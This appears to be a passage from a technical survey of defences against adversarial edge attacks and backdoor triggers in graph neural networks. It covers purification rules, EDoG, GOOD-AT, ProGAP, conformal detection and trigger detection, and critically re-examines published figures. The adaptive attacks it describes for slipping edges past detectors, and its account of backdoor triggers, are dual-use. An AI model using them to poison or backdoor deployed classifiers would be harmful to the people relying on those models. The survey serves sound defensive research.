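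$$\cos(z_u, z_v) = \frac{z_u \cdot z_v}{\|z_u\|\,\|z_v\|}$$

The table below gives the accuracy, in per cent, of GCNs before and after the deletions. The GCNs use embeddings from TAPE, in which GPT-3.5 writes an explanation of each text and a smaller language model encodes both the text and the explanation. Tape-arxiv23 is a citation dataset that is newer than many language models, so its labels are unlikely to be in their training data.

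| Attack | Cora | Pubmed | Tape-arxiv23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, no deletions | 81.7 | 93.1 | 74.5 |
| Metattack | 78.0 → 77.9 | 84.9 → 94.2 | 71.3 → 74.9 |
| DICE | 70.8 → 71.7 | 85.7 → 94.2 | 67.1 → 74.7 |

On Pubmed and Tape-arxiv23, the model was more accurate on the purified graphs than on the clean ones, probably because the rule also deleted genuine citations between dissimilar papers that had been lowering the model's accuracy. The rule barely helped on Cora.

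These experiments all used poisoning, so the model also trained on the purified graph. This matters especially for Metattack, which does most of its harm through training, as the weight-swapping experiment described earlier showed. The nine-point gain on Pubmed may therefore be much smaller for a model whose weights are fixed.

Ma and colleagues also found that the right threshold depends on the dataset and that more homophilous graphs typically need a lower one. Embeddings don't help if a node has no text, and an attacker who writes a new account's profile can imitate the target's profile. Ma and colleagues tested combined attacks on text and edges but report purification results only for attacks on edges.

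### EDoG: three tests for different sizes of attack

Both similarity rules evaluate each edge without using the rest of the graph. *EDoG* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) also uses the surrounding structure. It assumes that the defender has only the attacked graph, with no clean snapshot or information about the attack. EDoG gives each edge a suspicion score, which the defender can use to delete edges or to decide which ones to inspect first.

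It combines three components:

- Link prediction estimates how likely two nodes are to share an edge. It uses node embeddings from a GCN and five simpler measures, such as the number of common neighbours and the similarity of the nodes' features. An existing edge that the model considers unlikely is suspicious.
- A graph generator learns to build graphs one edge at a time. At each step, it gives every unconnected pair a score $s_{uv} = \theta_u^\top W \theta_v$, where $\theta_u$ and $\theta_v$ are the nodes' current embeddings and $W$ is a learned matrix, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. To assess an existing edge, EDoG adds a subgraph's edges in random order and averages the probabilities that the generator assigns to that edge along the way. A low average is suspicious.
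- Outlier detection looks at the predicted classes of the nodes around each edge, for example how many classes occur and how often the two most common ones appear. A one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the bulk of the data, then flags edges that fall outside it.

The generator needs mostly clean training examples, but the graph may contain adversarial edges. EDoG therefore trains it on many small subgraphs, each made up of a node and everything within two steps of it. In one version, link prediction first filters out the most suspicious half of the edges.

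The evaluation covers four types of attack, all of which only add edges. A single-edge attack adds one edge, direct and indirect attacks can each add as many edges as the target already has, and Metattack can add up to 5% of the graph's total.

#### Why one test isn't enough

Suppose each edge appears in 0.5% of the sampled subgraphs. A single adversarial edge then contaminates 0.5% of the generator's training examples, so the generator learns almost entirely from genuine structure and is likely to assign the adversarial edge a low probability. Sixteen adversarial edges can contaminate up to 8% of the examples, and the generator starts to learn such edges as normal structure.

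Small attacks are hard to catch with outlier detection. If a target has 12 neighbours of class A, adding one neighbour of class B makes the split 12 to 1, which is common among clean nodes. An attacker who adds 12 such neighbours, the full direct budget, makes the split 12 to 12, which is much rarer.

Large direct attacks also make link prediction less reliable. One link to a node of class B looks odd if the target's three other neighbours belong to class A. If the attacker adds three such links, each makes the other two look more plausible, because the target now seems to belong partly to class B. Xu, Yu and colleagues call this "the collective power of malicious edges".

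Their measurements on Cora show the effect. The table gives the AUC for ranking adversarial edges above genuine ones, with 0.5 again meaning chance.

| Attack | Target's degree | Link prediction | Generator, unfiltered | Outlier detection | EDoG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single edge | 1–5 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.95 |
| Single edge | above 5 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| Direct | 1–5 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.76 |
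| Direct | 5–10 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Direct | 10–15 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Direct | above 15 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| Indirect | 1–10 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.70 |
| Indirect | above 10 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| Metattack | any | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.69 |

The direct attack grows with the target's degree. As it does, link prediction's score falls from 0.83 to 0.32, which is worse than chance, while outlier detection's score rises from 0.43 to 0.91.

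If the degrees of an edge's two ends add up to more than six, EDoG averages the scores of the filtered generator, the unfiltered generator and outlier detection. Otherwise, it averages only the two generators' scores. Averaging is safer than relying on one component, but it can perform worse. Against direct attacks on nodes with more than 15 edges, EDoG reaches 0.62, while outlier detection alone reaches 0.91.

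Xu, Yu and colleagues report that over 99% of the subgraphs contained no adversarial edge in single-edge attacks, and over 90% in the other types. The second figure looks doubtful for Metattack, which adds one edge for every 20 in the original graph. If those edges were spread evenly, a subgraph with 20 edges would be clean with a probability of only (20/21)²⁰, or about 38%. Reaching 90% would require subgraphs of about two edges each, or heavily clustered adversarial edges. Metattack clusters its edges around training nodes, but the weak results against it suggest that the generator often trains on contaminated subgraphs.

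#### What the AUC means in practice

When the defender didn't know the attack type, EDoG's AUC was 0.86 for single-edge attacks, 0.76 for direct attacks, 0.83 for indirect attacks and 0.73 for Metattack. Each figure is an average over Cora, Citeseer and a large company's private graph of transaction rules. The mean of the four is 0.79, slightly below the "above 0.8" reported in the paper's abstract. If the defender knows the attack type and uses the component best suited to it, the average is close to 0.85.

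The private graph raises these averages. EDoG scored 0.97 against Metattack on that graph, but 0.69 on Cora and 0.52 on Citeseer, which is close to chance. Xu, Yu and colleagues also tested few targets on each real graph, with ten nodes for single-edge attacks, 20 for direct attacks and six for indirect ones. The attacks had succeeded on all of these nodes.

The Katz index, a much simpler score, did almost as well against single-edge attacks, with an AUC of 0.85. It counts the walks between two nodes and gives shorter walks more weight. It was clearly weaker against direct attacks, with an AUC of 0.62.

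An AUC of 0.86 is also weak for a rule that deletes edges, because an adversarial edge ranks, on average, as less suspicious than 14% of the genuine ones. In Cora, a deployer working down the list would delete about 750 genuine edges before reaching the one the attacker added. EDoG is more useful for ranking the edges of a node that another detector has already flagged. If that node has six edges, a reviewer can check the two or three most suspicious by hand.

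#### EDoG's own adaptive test

In the adaptive test, the attacker knows the whole pipeline. They use EDoG to score every pair of nodes in the clean graph, then add edges only between pairs in the least suspicious quarter. In most cases, this restriction reduced the attack's success rate by over 50%, which Xu, Yu and colleagues take as evidence that EDoG is hard to bypass.

The test supports a narrower conclusion because it measures how often the restricted attack fools the model, not how often EDoG catches the added edges. The scores can also change once those edges are in the graph. The experimenters chose the 25% limit, but an attacker could try 50%, or allow one suspicious edge among several innocent-looking ones, and keep whichever attack works best.

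### GOOD-AT: learning from simulated attacks

A deployer who has a clean graph can use it to generate examples of adversarial edges. Li and colleagues do this in their method, GOOD-AT. They treat adversarial edges as out-of-distribution samples, meaning samples from a different source than the genuine edges, and train a classifier to tell the two apart. The classifier can find differences that no hand-written rule covers.

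The method first trains a two-layer GCN on the clean graph and fixes its weights. It then attacks this GCN with PGD. The edges that PGD adds become the positive examples for a detector, and the graph's original edges become the negative ones. The detector represents an edge between $u$ and $v$ by joining four vectors end to end:

$$e_{uv} = \big[\, f(\hat{A},X)_u,\; f(\hat{A},X)_v,\; x_u,\; x_v \,\big]$$

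Here $f(\hat{A},X)_u$ is the GCN's representation of node $u$ on the attacked graph $\hat{A}$, and $x_u$ is the node's original feature vector. The GCN's representation contains information about the node's neighbourhood, but an attack can distort it. The original features are a backup, since GOOD-AT assumes that the attacker changes only edges.

PGD draws its final edges at random, so repeated attacks on the same graph give different results. GOOD-AT runs the attack $K$ times and trains a small two-layer neural network as a detector on each result. At prediction time, it deletes an edge if any of the $K$ detectors flags it, then runs the fixed GCN on the remaining graph.

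#### Results with a fixed model

The inductive experiment by Li and colleagues is the most relevant to a deployed model. They hide the test nodes and their edges during training, so the GCN and the detectors first process those nodes in the attacked graph. The table gives percentage accuracy after PGD changed 10% of the edges.

| Defence | Cora | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
| None (GCN) | 59.3 | 49.8 |
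| Jaccard rule | 70.3 | 59.8 |
| Soft-Median, which limits the influence of unusual neighbours | 67.2 | 62.3 |
| GOOD-AT | 76.0 | 69.2 |

The Jaccard rule recovers 11 points on Cora against an attack that ignores it, which makes it a useful baseline for any learned detector.

PGD also produced the detectors' training examples, so these results might not carry over to other attacks. Li and colleagues therefore tried PR-BCD and GR-BCD, two gradient attacks designed for larger graphs. With 15% of Cora's edges changed, accuracy was 82.0% and 83.2% respectively, compared with 81.6% under PGD. Since PGD also uses gradients, these results are weaker evidence about attacks that choose edges differently. The detectors still worked when Li and colleagues replaced the GCN with three other GNNs.

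A further test used graphs from attacks that Mujkanovic and colleagues had designed for other models. The score is the area between a model's accuracy curve as the attack budget grows and the accuracy of a model that ignores edges, scaled so that the edge-free model gets 0 and perfect accuracy gets 1. A GCN that lost no accuracy under attack would score 0.61 on Cora and 0.22 on Citeseer. GOOD-AT came close to this on Cora, scoring between 0.54 and 0.58. On Citeseer it scored between 0.10 and 0.18, so the attacks removed up to about half of the graph's contribution to accuracy.

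The published accuracy figures don't all agree. For PGD with 15% of Cora's edges changed, one table gives 81.6% and another gives 76.8% for the version with 20 detectors. Both are well above the undefended GCN's 66.4%, but they differ by about five points, which is more than many of the gaps between published defences.

#### Two attacks that know the detectors

Li and colleagues also designed two attacks against GOOD-AT itself, in which the attacker has full access to the detectors.

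The first, resampling, changes only PGD's last step. Whenever PGD draws an edge that a detector would flag, the attacker discards it, sets its probability to zero and draws again until the budget runs out. The second adds a penalty to the attack's loss:

$$L_{\text{all}} = L_{\text{atk}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{N^2K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat{A}_{ij}\,f_d^{\,k}(e_{ij})$$

$N$ is the number of nodes, $f_d^{\,k}$ is the output of detector $k$, and $\lambda$ sets the importance of avoiding detection. The penalty steers the search away from suspicious edges from the start. These are the accuracies on Cora, in per cent:

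| Edges changed | GCN, ordinary PGD | GOOD-AT, ordinary PGD | GOOD-AT, resampling | GOOD-AT, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 78.3 | 84.3 | 82.6 | 82.9 |
| 9% | 72.2 | 82.7 | 79.4 | 80.5 |
| 15% | 66.4 | 81.6 | 76.5 | 78.6 |

At 15%, an attacker who knows the detectors can lower GOOD-AT's accuracy by another five points, but avoiding detection also weakens the attack. The resampled edges get past the detectors, so GOOD-AT does roughly as well on that graph as an undefended GCN would. We can therefore use 76.5% as an estimate of any GCN's accuracy under attack with undetectable edges, compared with 66.4% for unrestricted ones. If clean accuracy is about 85%, evading the detectors reduces the damage by around half.

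Li and colleagues propose a general trade-off on this basis. The more an added edge differs from genuine ones, the more harm it does and the easier it is to detect, so a stealthier attack does less damage. They describe this as a hypothesis supported by experiments but not proved.

This result may not hold against stronger attacks. Resampling picks from the edges left over after a search that ignored the detectors, rather than searching for the most harmful undetectable edges. An attacker who excluded detectable edges before optimising might do better. The penalty attack accounts for the detectors during its search but did less harm than resampling, which suggests that a better-tuned version might be stronger. Independent adaptive evaluations have overturned the initial claims of several other defences.

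The experiments also measure average accuracy, but a targeted attacker needs only one wrong prediction. In the toy model at the beginning, any new neighbour with a feature below −0.9 changes the target's class. A neighbour at −1 does less damage than one at −1.5 and looks less unusual, but the attacker succeeds either way.

### What it costs to let any one detector delete an edge

With ten detectors, an adversarial edge has to get past all ten, but a genuine edge has to as well. Suppose each detector wrongly flags 1% of clean edges and their errors are independent. The share of clean edges that at least one detector flags is

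$$1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 0.096$$

The ensemble would therefore delete 9.6% of the genuine edges, or about 520 in Cora. Twenty detectors would delete 18.2%. With ten detectors, a node with five genuine edges has about a 39% chance of losing at least one of them. If the deployer wants the ten-detector ensemble to delete only 1% of genuine edges, each detector can wrongly flag only about 0.1% of them.

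In practice, the errors won't be independent. GOOD-AT's detectors all train on the same genuine edges, so an unusual but legitimate edge is likely to trigger several of them. If they all made the same mistakes, the ensemble would delete just 1% of genuine edges. The true share lies between that and the figure for independent errors. These losses seem to have done little harm in Li and colleagues' experiments. On the unattacked Cora graph, accuracy was 84.5% with five detectors and 85.3% with 20. With 15% of the edges changed, the additional detectors raised accuracy from 73.4% to 76.8%.

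Accuracy can hide the deletion of clean edges, though, because a node with many neighbours can lose one without its prediction changing. A deployer should count these deletions directly, using clean edges that the detectors didn't see in training, since the detectors learned to accept the training graph's edges specifically.

If the detectors flag too many clean edges, it is easy to require two of them to agree before an edge is deleted. Under the same assumption of independence, two or more of ten detectors flag only 0.4% of clean edges, or about 23 edges in Cora. However, an adversarial edge that only one detector flags is then kept. Li and colleagues chose the rule that misses the fewest attacks, which makes sense if deleting a genuine edge does little harm, but less sense if each edge is a payment that an investigator might need.

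### ProGAP: moving a detector to another graph

GOOD-AT has to simulate attacks and train new detectors for every graph. Xue, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge*, try to avoid this with ProGAP, which trains one edge detector on a graph with plenty of data and reuses it on other graphs. The source graph in their experiments was Pubmed or one of two product networks, Computers and Photo.

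The detector has two parts. One uses the same four vectors as GOOD-AT to produce a score $t_{uv}$ for how genuine an edge looks, again learning from simulated PGD attacks. The other is the cosine similarity $s_{uv}$ of the two nodes' features. A learned weight $\alpha$ combines them:

$$d_{uv} = \alpha\, t_{uv} + (1-\alpha)\, s_{uv}$$

ProGAP deletes an edge if $d_{uv}$ falls below a threshold. But features and neighbourhoods differ between graphs, so a detector trained on medical papers may give inaccurate scores for computer-science papers. Retraining the detector would correct the scores but lose the benefit of reusing it.

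#### Adjusting the input instead of the detector

ProGAP keeps the detector's weights frozen and adjusts its input by prompt learning. Each prompt is a vector of numbers that the method adds to the features of selected nodes and tunes on the new graph.

For example, two nodes with features (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0. If the method adds the prompt (1, 1) to both, their features become (2, 1) and (1, 2), and the similarity rises to 0.8. The frozen detector would then be much more likely to keep the edge between them. However, a badly tuned prompt can make an adversarial edge look just as plausible.

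ProGAP uses two prompts, one for nodes with few neighbours and one for nodes that differ from their neighbours, because attacks tend to exploit both kinds. A node counts as having few neighbours if its degree is below

$$\tau_{\text{degree}} = \mu_d - H\sigma_d$$

where $\mu_d$ and $\sigma_d$ are the mean and standard deviation of the degrees, and $H$ is the average feature similarity across edges. With a mean of 4, a standard deviation of 5 and an $H$ of 0.2, the threshold is 3, so the rule selects nodes with one or two neighbours. If $H$ were 0.8, the threshold would be 0 and the rule would select no nodes at all. A similar formula selects nodes that are unlike their neighbours. ProGAP then gives the prompts to nodes whose edges lead mostly to the nodes it has selected, since the effects of an attack spread to neighbours.

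ProGAP trains the prompts together with the final part of the classifier, using the new graph's labelled nodes and a few unlabelled ones whose labels an edge-free model confidently predicts. Because it changes the classifier, ProGAP isn't purely a post-hoc defence. A deployer who may not alter the classifier would have to tune the prompts alone, which is a different method from the one Xue and colleagues tested.

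#### Results and adaptive tests

The main experiments poison graphs by changing 25% or 50% of their edges, far more than the 5% common in other papers. When Metattack changed half of Citeseer's edges, ProGAP with a detector from Pubmed reached 69.7% accuracy, compared with 41.2% for an undefended GCN and 65.0% for the best competing defence. Across four datasets, ProGAP had the highest accuracy in 22 of 28 settings, although four of the 28 seem to be clean graphs.

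The choice of source graph affects clean accuracy. On the unattacked Cora graph, ProGAP reached 80.5% with a detector from Pubmed but 77.5% with one from Photo. This may be because citation graphs such as Cora and Pubmed resemble each other more than they resemble product networks such as Photo. A deployer should therefore try more than one source if they can.

Xue and colleagues also removed one component at a time. Under Metattack at 25% on Cora, accuracy was 77.4% with the full method, 62.8% without the learned part of the detector and 65.7% without the feature similarity. Removing either prompt lowered accuracy by less than three points, so the two edge scores contributed far more than the prompts in this setting. Under another attack, GraD, removing the prompt for dissimilar nodes lowered accuracy by seven points.

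Reusing a detector saves time. ProGAP purified and classified Pubmed in 10.1 seconds, while four competitors took between 13.1 and 169.5 seconds. Neither this comparison nor the accuracy comparison with eight defences included GOOD-AT, the method most similar to ProGAP. The experiments therefore don't show whether transferring a detector is better than training one on the deployer's own graph.

For a fixed model, the adaptive evasion results are the most relevant:

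| Model | Cora | Citeseer | Cora-ML | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 59.0 | 45.4 | 64.8 | 82.4 |
| Soft-Median | 63.2 | 52.9 | 61.2 | out of memory |
| ProGAP | 71.5 | 66.0 | 73.9 | 84.0 |

Xue and colleagues conclude that ProGAP remains robust against an attacker with complete information about it. But they describe the attacks as "targeting classical defenses" and state no attack budget. If the attacks were designed for older defences and then applied to ProGAP, the results show how well those attacks transfer, not what an attacker with access to the prompts and the frozen detector could do. That attacker could repeat Li and colleagues' resampling attack with little extra work, and would have more reason to try if many deployers shared the same detector.

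### Edges that the attacker removed

All of these methods only delete edges, so none can restore an edge that the attacker removed. In the Nettack example from Cora-ML, the target originally had three neighbours. A perfect detector would delete both added edges and leave the target with two of its original neighbours, because the attacker removed the edge to the third. If the attacker cuts all of a node's edges, an edge detector has nothing to score at that node.

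Published results understate this problem when the attacks they test mostly add edges. Metattack mostly inserts edges, and EDoG's experiments used only insertions. Xu, Yu and colleagues argue that adding edges is usually easier than removing them, since an author can cite another paper but can't remove a citation from someone else's. Removal can be easier on a social network, where a user can usually end a connection alone but needs the other person's consent to create one.

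They suggest that a defender could look for removed edges in the inverse graph, which connects every pair of nodes that the original doesn't. This is hard because unconnected pairs far outnumber edges. A detector that wrongly restored 1% of Cora's unconnected pairs would add about 36,600 false edges, nearly seven times the number of real ones. Methods that learn to reconstruct the graph face the same imbalance. A deployer with a trusted snapshot can instead list the edges that have disappeared since then and check only those.

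## Detecting attacked graphs and setting the false alarm rate

In graph classification, a detector gives each whole graph, such as a molecule, a single score. The deployer often has many separate clean graphs to compare with a new one, which makes false alarms easier to control than when the data is one large network.

*Adversarial Detection on Graph Structured Data* (2020) was, by its own account, the first work on detecting attacks against graph classifiers. Its detector uses subgraph networks, in which each node represents a small piece of the original graph. In the simplest kind, every edge becomes a node, and two of these nodes are linked if their edges share an endpoint. In a molecule's graph, for example, adding a bond between two atoms that already have three bonds each adds one node and six links to the subgraph network, so a small edit to the original graph causes a larger change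 there. The experiments covered five datasets and three attack strategies. The paper also includes a "joint" detector for unknown attacks.

### Turning a score into a p-value

Ennadir, Alkhatib and colleagues (2023), in *Conformalized Adversarial Attack Detection for Graph Neural Networks*, concentrate on the threshold. They use conformal prediction, which ranks a new input's score among the scores of held-out data. The deployer needs clean graphs from the same source as the ones the model will receive, but no examples of real attacks. The method has six steps:

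1. Split the clean graphs into a training set and a calibration set.
2. Create synthetic attacks by perturbing training graphs that the deployed model classifies correctly.
3. Train a second GNN, the scorer, to give perturbed graphs higher scores than clean ones.
4. Run the scorer on the calibration graphs, which it has never seen, and store their scores.
5. Score the new graph and compute its p-value, which is roughly the share of calibration graphs with higher scores.
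6. Flag the new graph if its p-value is below the chosen level $\varepsilon$.

The formula for the p-value is

$$p = \frac{|\{i : \alpha_i > \alpha_{\text{new}}\}| + \tau\,|\{i : \alpha_i = \alpha_{\text{new}}\}|}{q+1}$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the score of calibration graph $i$, $q$ is the number of calibration graphs, and $\tau$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. Suppose there are 99 calibration graphs, three of them score higher than the new graph, and none ties with it. Then $p$ is 3/100, or 0.03, and the method flags the graph at the 5% level.

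If the new graph is clean, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. The method flags it only if it ranks in the top five, with at most four calibration graphs scoring higher, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%. This argument requires the clean graphs to be exchangeable, meaning they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Graphs drawn independently from one fixed distribution meet this condition.

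The guarantee holds for any scorer, even one that returns random numbers, which would flag 5% of clean graphs and 5% of attacked ones. It doesn't cover the detection rate, which depends on how well the scorer separates attacked graphs from clean ones.

The method treats the deployed model as a black box, so it works as a post-hoc defence. It also accepts other scores, so a deployer could rank the output of an existing detector in the same way. Unlike the first node test, this would not require assuming that clean scores follow a normal distribution.

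### A missing 1 and the size of the calibration set

The standard conformal p-value also counts the new graph itself:

$$p_{\text{std}} = \frac{1 + |\{i : \alpha_i \ge \alpha_{\text{new}}\}|}{q+1}$$

In the example, this gives 0.04 instead of 0.03. A randomised version multiplies the added 1 by $\tau$ and gives a value between the two. All three flag the graph at the 5% level.

The difference matters more when the calibration set is small. With 20 calibration graphs, the formula from Ennadir and colleagues flags a new graph if at most one of them scores higher, since 1/21 is below 0.05. A clean graph ranks first or second among the 21 graphs with a probability of 2/21, or 9.5%, almost twice the intended rate. The standard formula flags a new graph only if it ranks first, so its false alarm rate is 4.8%. Small calibration sets are realistic, because MUTAG, one of the datasets in the experiments,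 has only 187 graphs.

Leaving out the 1 also makes $p$ zero whenever the new graph scores above every calibration graph, so the method would flag it at any level. The smallest p-value the standard formula can give is $1/(q+1)$, so a deployer who uses it needs at least 19 calibration graphs to flag any graph at the 5% level, 99 at 1% and 999 at 0.1%.

Even with the standard formula, the false alarm rate is 5% only on average over possible calibration sets. For a single set of 99 graphs, the actual rate follows a beta distribution with a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points, so a deployer could easily get 3% or 7%. With 999 graphs, the standard deviation falls to 0.7 points.

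### Results against random noise

Ennadir and colleagues measured false alarms on four datasets of molecules and proteins. The observed rates ranged from 2.7% to 6.3% at the 5% level and from 6.3% to 11.3% at the 10% level. Four of the 16 rates exceeded the nominal level, two of them on the protein dataset D&D at the 5% level. Excesses this small are unsurprising, given how much the rate varies between calibration sets.

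The detection test used equal numbers of clean and attacked graphs from three of the datasets, and accuracy ranged from 82.9% to 96.1%. Accuracy depends on both the detection rate and the false alarm rate, which the paper doesn't report separately here. If the false alarm rate was 5%, the detection rate was about 71% at the lowest accuracy and about 97% at the highest.

The attacks in this test were Gaussian noise scaled by 0.5 or 1, the same kind of noise the scorer was trained on. Ennadir and colleagues state this as an assumption of their evaluation. But a real attacker searches for the few edits that do the most harm instead of adding random noise.

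The noise may also be much easier to detect than a real attack. The paper doesn't explain how the noise becomes edges. If the experimenters added it to the adjacency matrix and rounded each entry to 0 or 1, a scale of 0.5 would flip about 16% of all node pairs. A typical graph in the PROTEINS dataset has 39 nodes, 73 edges and 741 node pairs, so the attack would change about 118 pairs, which is more than the number of edges in the graph. Without rounding, the attacked graphs would contain fractional entries, which no clean graph has. In either case, the accuracy figures are weak evidence about an attack that changes one or two edges.

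A deployer can improve on this by running PGD or another real attack in step 2, but should then test the scorer on a different attack. The false alarm guarantee holds whichever attack they choose, so they can safely experiment.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a model receives 10,000 graphs and 1% of them are attacked. With a 5% false alarm rate and a 90% detection rate, the detector raises 495 false alarms on the 9,900 clean graphs and 90 true alarms on the 100 attacked ones. Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or about 15%, are correct.

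On a balanced test set, the same detector would look excellent. If half of the 10,000 graphs were attacked, it would raise 4,500 true alarms and 250 false ones, and 95% of its alarms would be real. In general, if a share $\pi$ of inputs is attacked, the detection rate is $d$ and the false alarm rate is $a$, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi)a}$$

A stricter threshold increases this share but misses more attacks. In the table below, 1% of the 10,000 graphs are attacked, and the detection rates are assumed for illustration.

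| False alarm rate | Detection rate | False alarms | True alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 495 | 90 | 15% | 10 |
| 1% | 70% | 99 | 70 | 41% | 30 |
| 0.1% | 40% | 10 | 40 | 80% | 60 |

When attacks are rarer, a larger share of alarms are false. If 0.1% of graphs were attacked, the detector in the first row would raise about 500 false alarms and nine true ones.

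The deployer rarely knows what share of graphs are attacked, but knows how many alarms the staff can handle. If the staff can review 100 of every 10,000 graphs, the false alarm rate can't exceed about 1%, and the calibration set needs at least 99 graphs. The deployer can then measure the detection rate at that threshold and decide whether it justifies the work.

### When the clean graphs change

The calibration scores describe the clean graphs the deployer had when calibrating the detector. If a chemistry team starts working on larger molecules, the new graphs may score higher without being attacked, and the false alarm rate will rise. The rate can also fall, which is harder to notice because the only symptom is missed attacks.

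The total alarm rate gives some warning. In the example with 585 alarms, the rate is 5.9%. A jump to 12% could mean that the clean graphs have changed or that an attacker has become more active. Reviewing a random sample of the alarms can help tell which happened.

Recalibration means replacing the stored scores with scores from recent clean graphs. It doesn't require retraining the scorer. Using only recent graphs that raised no alarm makes the new threshold too low, because it leaves out the highest-scoring 5% of clean graphs. After one such update, the false alarm rate is 1 − 0.95², or 9.8%, and after two it is 14.3%.

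Using every recent graph without checking any has the opposite problem. Suppose five of the 99 new calibration graphs are attacked and have the five highest scores. At the 5% level, the detector will flag a graph only if it scores above at least one of those five, so most similar attacks will go undetected. As with Bayram and Cordy's detector for injected nodes, monitoring false alarms wouldn't reveal the loss of detection. It is safer to draw a random sample of recent graphs, review every graph in it, and keep the clean ones whether or not they raised an alarm.

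### What to do with a flagged graph

The simplest response is to reject the graph. This is reasonable if the sender can submit it again with better evidence, but in the example it would also turn away 495 legitimate graphs. In drug screening, some of those could be useful compounds.

Another option is to send the graph to a reviewer. But Jiang and Li (2022) point out in *Defending Against Backdoor Attack on Graph Nerual Network by Explainability* that while people can easily see that a picture has the wrong label, they usually can't determine a graph's true label from its nodes and edges. The reviewer therefore needs other evidence, such as a laboratory measurement, the original file or a record of who edited the graph.

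A third response is to switch to a fallback model that the attack is unlikely to fool, such as one based only on the counts of each type of atom. Suppose the GNN classifies 85% of clean graphs and none of the attacked ones correctly, while the fallback classifies 75% of both correctly. Using the fallback for all 585 alarms loses about 50 correct predictions on the false alarms and gains about 68 on the real ones. If fewer than about 0.7% of graphs were attacked, the fallback would lose more correct predictions than it gained.

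The right choice depends on how harmful each kind of error is, and a deployer can combine the options. For instance, the fallback model could handle every alarm immediately, and a reviewer could check only the cases where the two models disagree.

### Why nodes are harder than separate graphs

Ennadir and colleagues suggest adapting their method to node classification but list this as an open problem because nodes in one graph aren't independent. A node's score depends on its neighbours, and the same neighbour may affect both a calibration node and the node under test.

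Dependence alone doesn't rule out the method, because exchangeability is a weaker condition than independence. Suppose the deployer picks calibration nodes at random from a fixed clean graph and computes all scores on that graph, using a scorer that didn't train on any of the nodes' labels. A GNN ignores the order in which nodes are listed, so any of these nodes could equally well have been the test node, and the ranking argument still holds. Conformal methods for node classification rely on this symmetry. They usually return a set of classes that contains the true one with a chosen probability. This guarantee applies to clean nodes and, like the one for whole graphs, doesn't cover attack detection.

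The symmetry no longer holds when new nodes arrive after calibration, because new accounts differ from old ones even without an attack. One remedy is to calibrate separately by account age, comparing an account in its first week with the first-week records of older accounts. Each age group needs at least 19 calibration nodes of its own for a 5% false alarm rate.

An attack can also change the scores of clean nodes near its target. Those nodes are no longer exchangeable with nodes from the clean graph, so one attack can trigger a cluster of alarms on accounts that the attacker did not modify.

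### Triggers planted during training

In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a pattern called a trigger to some training examples and gives them a chosen label. The model learns to associate the trigger with that label but otherwise behaves normally. After deployment, the attacker adds the trigger to an input to get that label. Backdoors therefore matter most when somebody else supplied the model or its training data.

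#### Whole graphs

Jiang and Li detect triggers by measuring how much a prediction depends on a few edges. An explanation method first ranks the edges by importance to the prediction. Fidelity is the drop in the predicted class's probability when the important edges are deleted, and infidelity is the drop when only those edges remain. The detector's score is fidelity minus infidelity.

Suppose a clean molecule's predicted probability falls from 0.90 to 0.60 without its important edges and to 0.70 with only those edges. Its score is 0.30 − 0.20, or 0.10. If a trigger accounts for nearly all of another graph's prediction, the probability might fall from 0.98 to 0.10 without the trigger and to 0.97 with only the trigger, for a score of 0.88 − 0.01, or 0.87.

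The threshold is the highest score in a small clean validation set. By the conformal argument, a new clean graph scores above all $q$ validation graphs with probability $1/(q+1)$, so 99 validation graphs give a false alarm rate of about 1%. But a single unusual validation graph can raise the threshold enough that the detector misses many triggers. Choosing the threshold by rank, to match a chosen false alarm rate, would be less fragile.

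After an alarm, the method deletes the most important edges and runs the model again. It deletes fewer edges when importance is concentrated in a small part of the graph, since that suggests a small trigger. On MUTAG, with triggers 20% as large as an average graph, this cut the attack success rate (the share of triggered inputs that receive the attacker's label) from 77% to 5%. In the same setting, accuracy on clean graphs from AIDS, another dataset of molecules, fell by four points. Most of the triggers the method missed were in sparse graphs, where every edge matters to the prediction and the trigger doesn't stand out.

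*Graph Neural Backdoor* (2024), a survey, noted that existing detection methods needed access to the training graphs and the model's parameters. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *GraphProt*, proposed a defence that needs only the input graph and a few queries to the model. GraphProt first clusters the nodes twice, once by their connections and once by their features, and removes nodes that fall in the smaller cluster both times. It then samples several subgraphs, each with about 20% of the remaining nodes, and takes a majority vote over the model's predictions. Most subgraphs should contain too little of the trigger to activate the backdoor.

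With five samples spread across the graph's structure, GraphProt lowered the success rate of the GTA backdoor attack on a GCN from 74–100% to 11–18% on six datasets. The remaining successes may not all be due to the backdoor, because the same attack also succeeded on 9% to 21% of inputs to models without one. Accuracy on clean graphs was 1.9 to 5.1 points below that of a model without a backdoor. GraphProt doesn't raise an alarm, but a deployer could treat a disagreement between the vote and the original prediction as one.

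This defence depends on the trigger being a small part of the graph. Graphs in the AIDS dataset have about 16 nodes on average, and the attack success rate rose sharply when the trigger reached about eight nodes. Samples from such graphs contain only about three nodes, so good accuracy on them suggests that the labels depend little on larger structures. Accuracy may fall much more when labels depend on rings or long chains.

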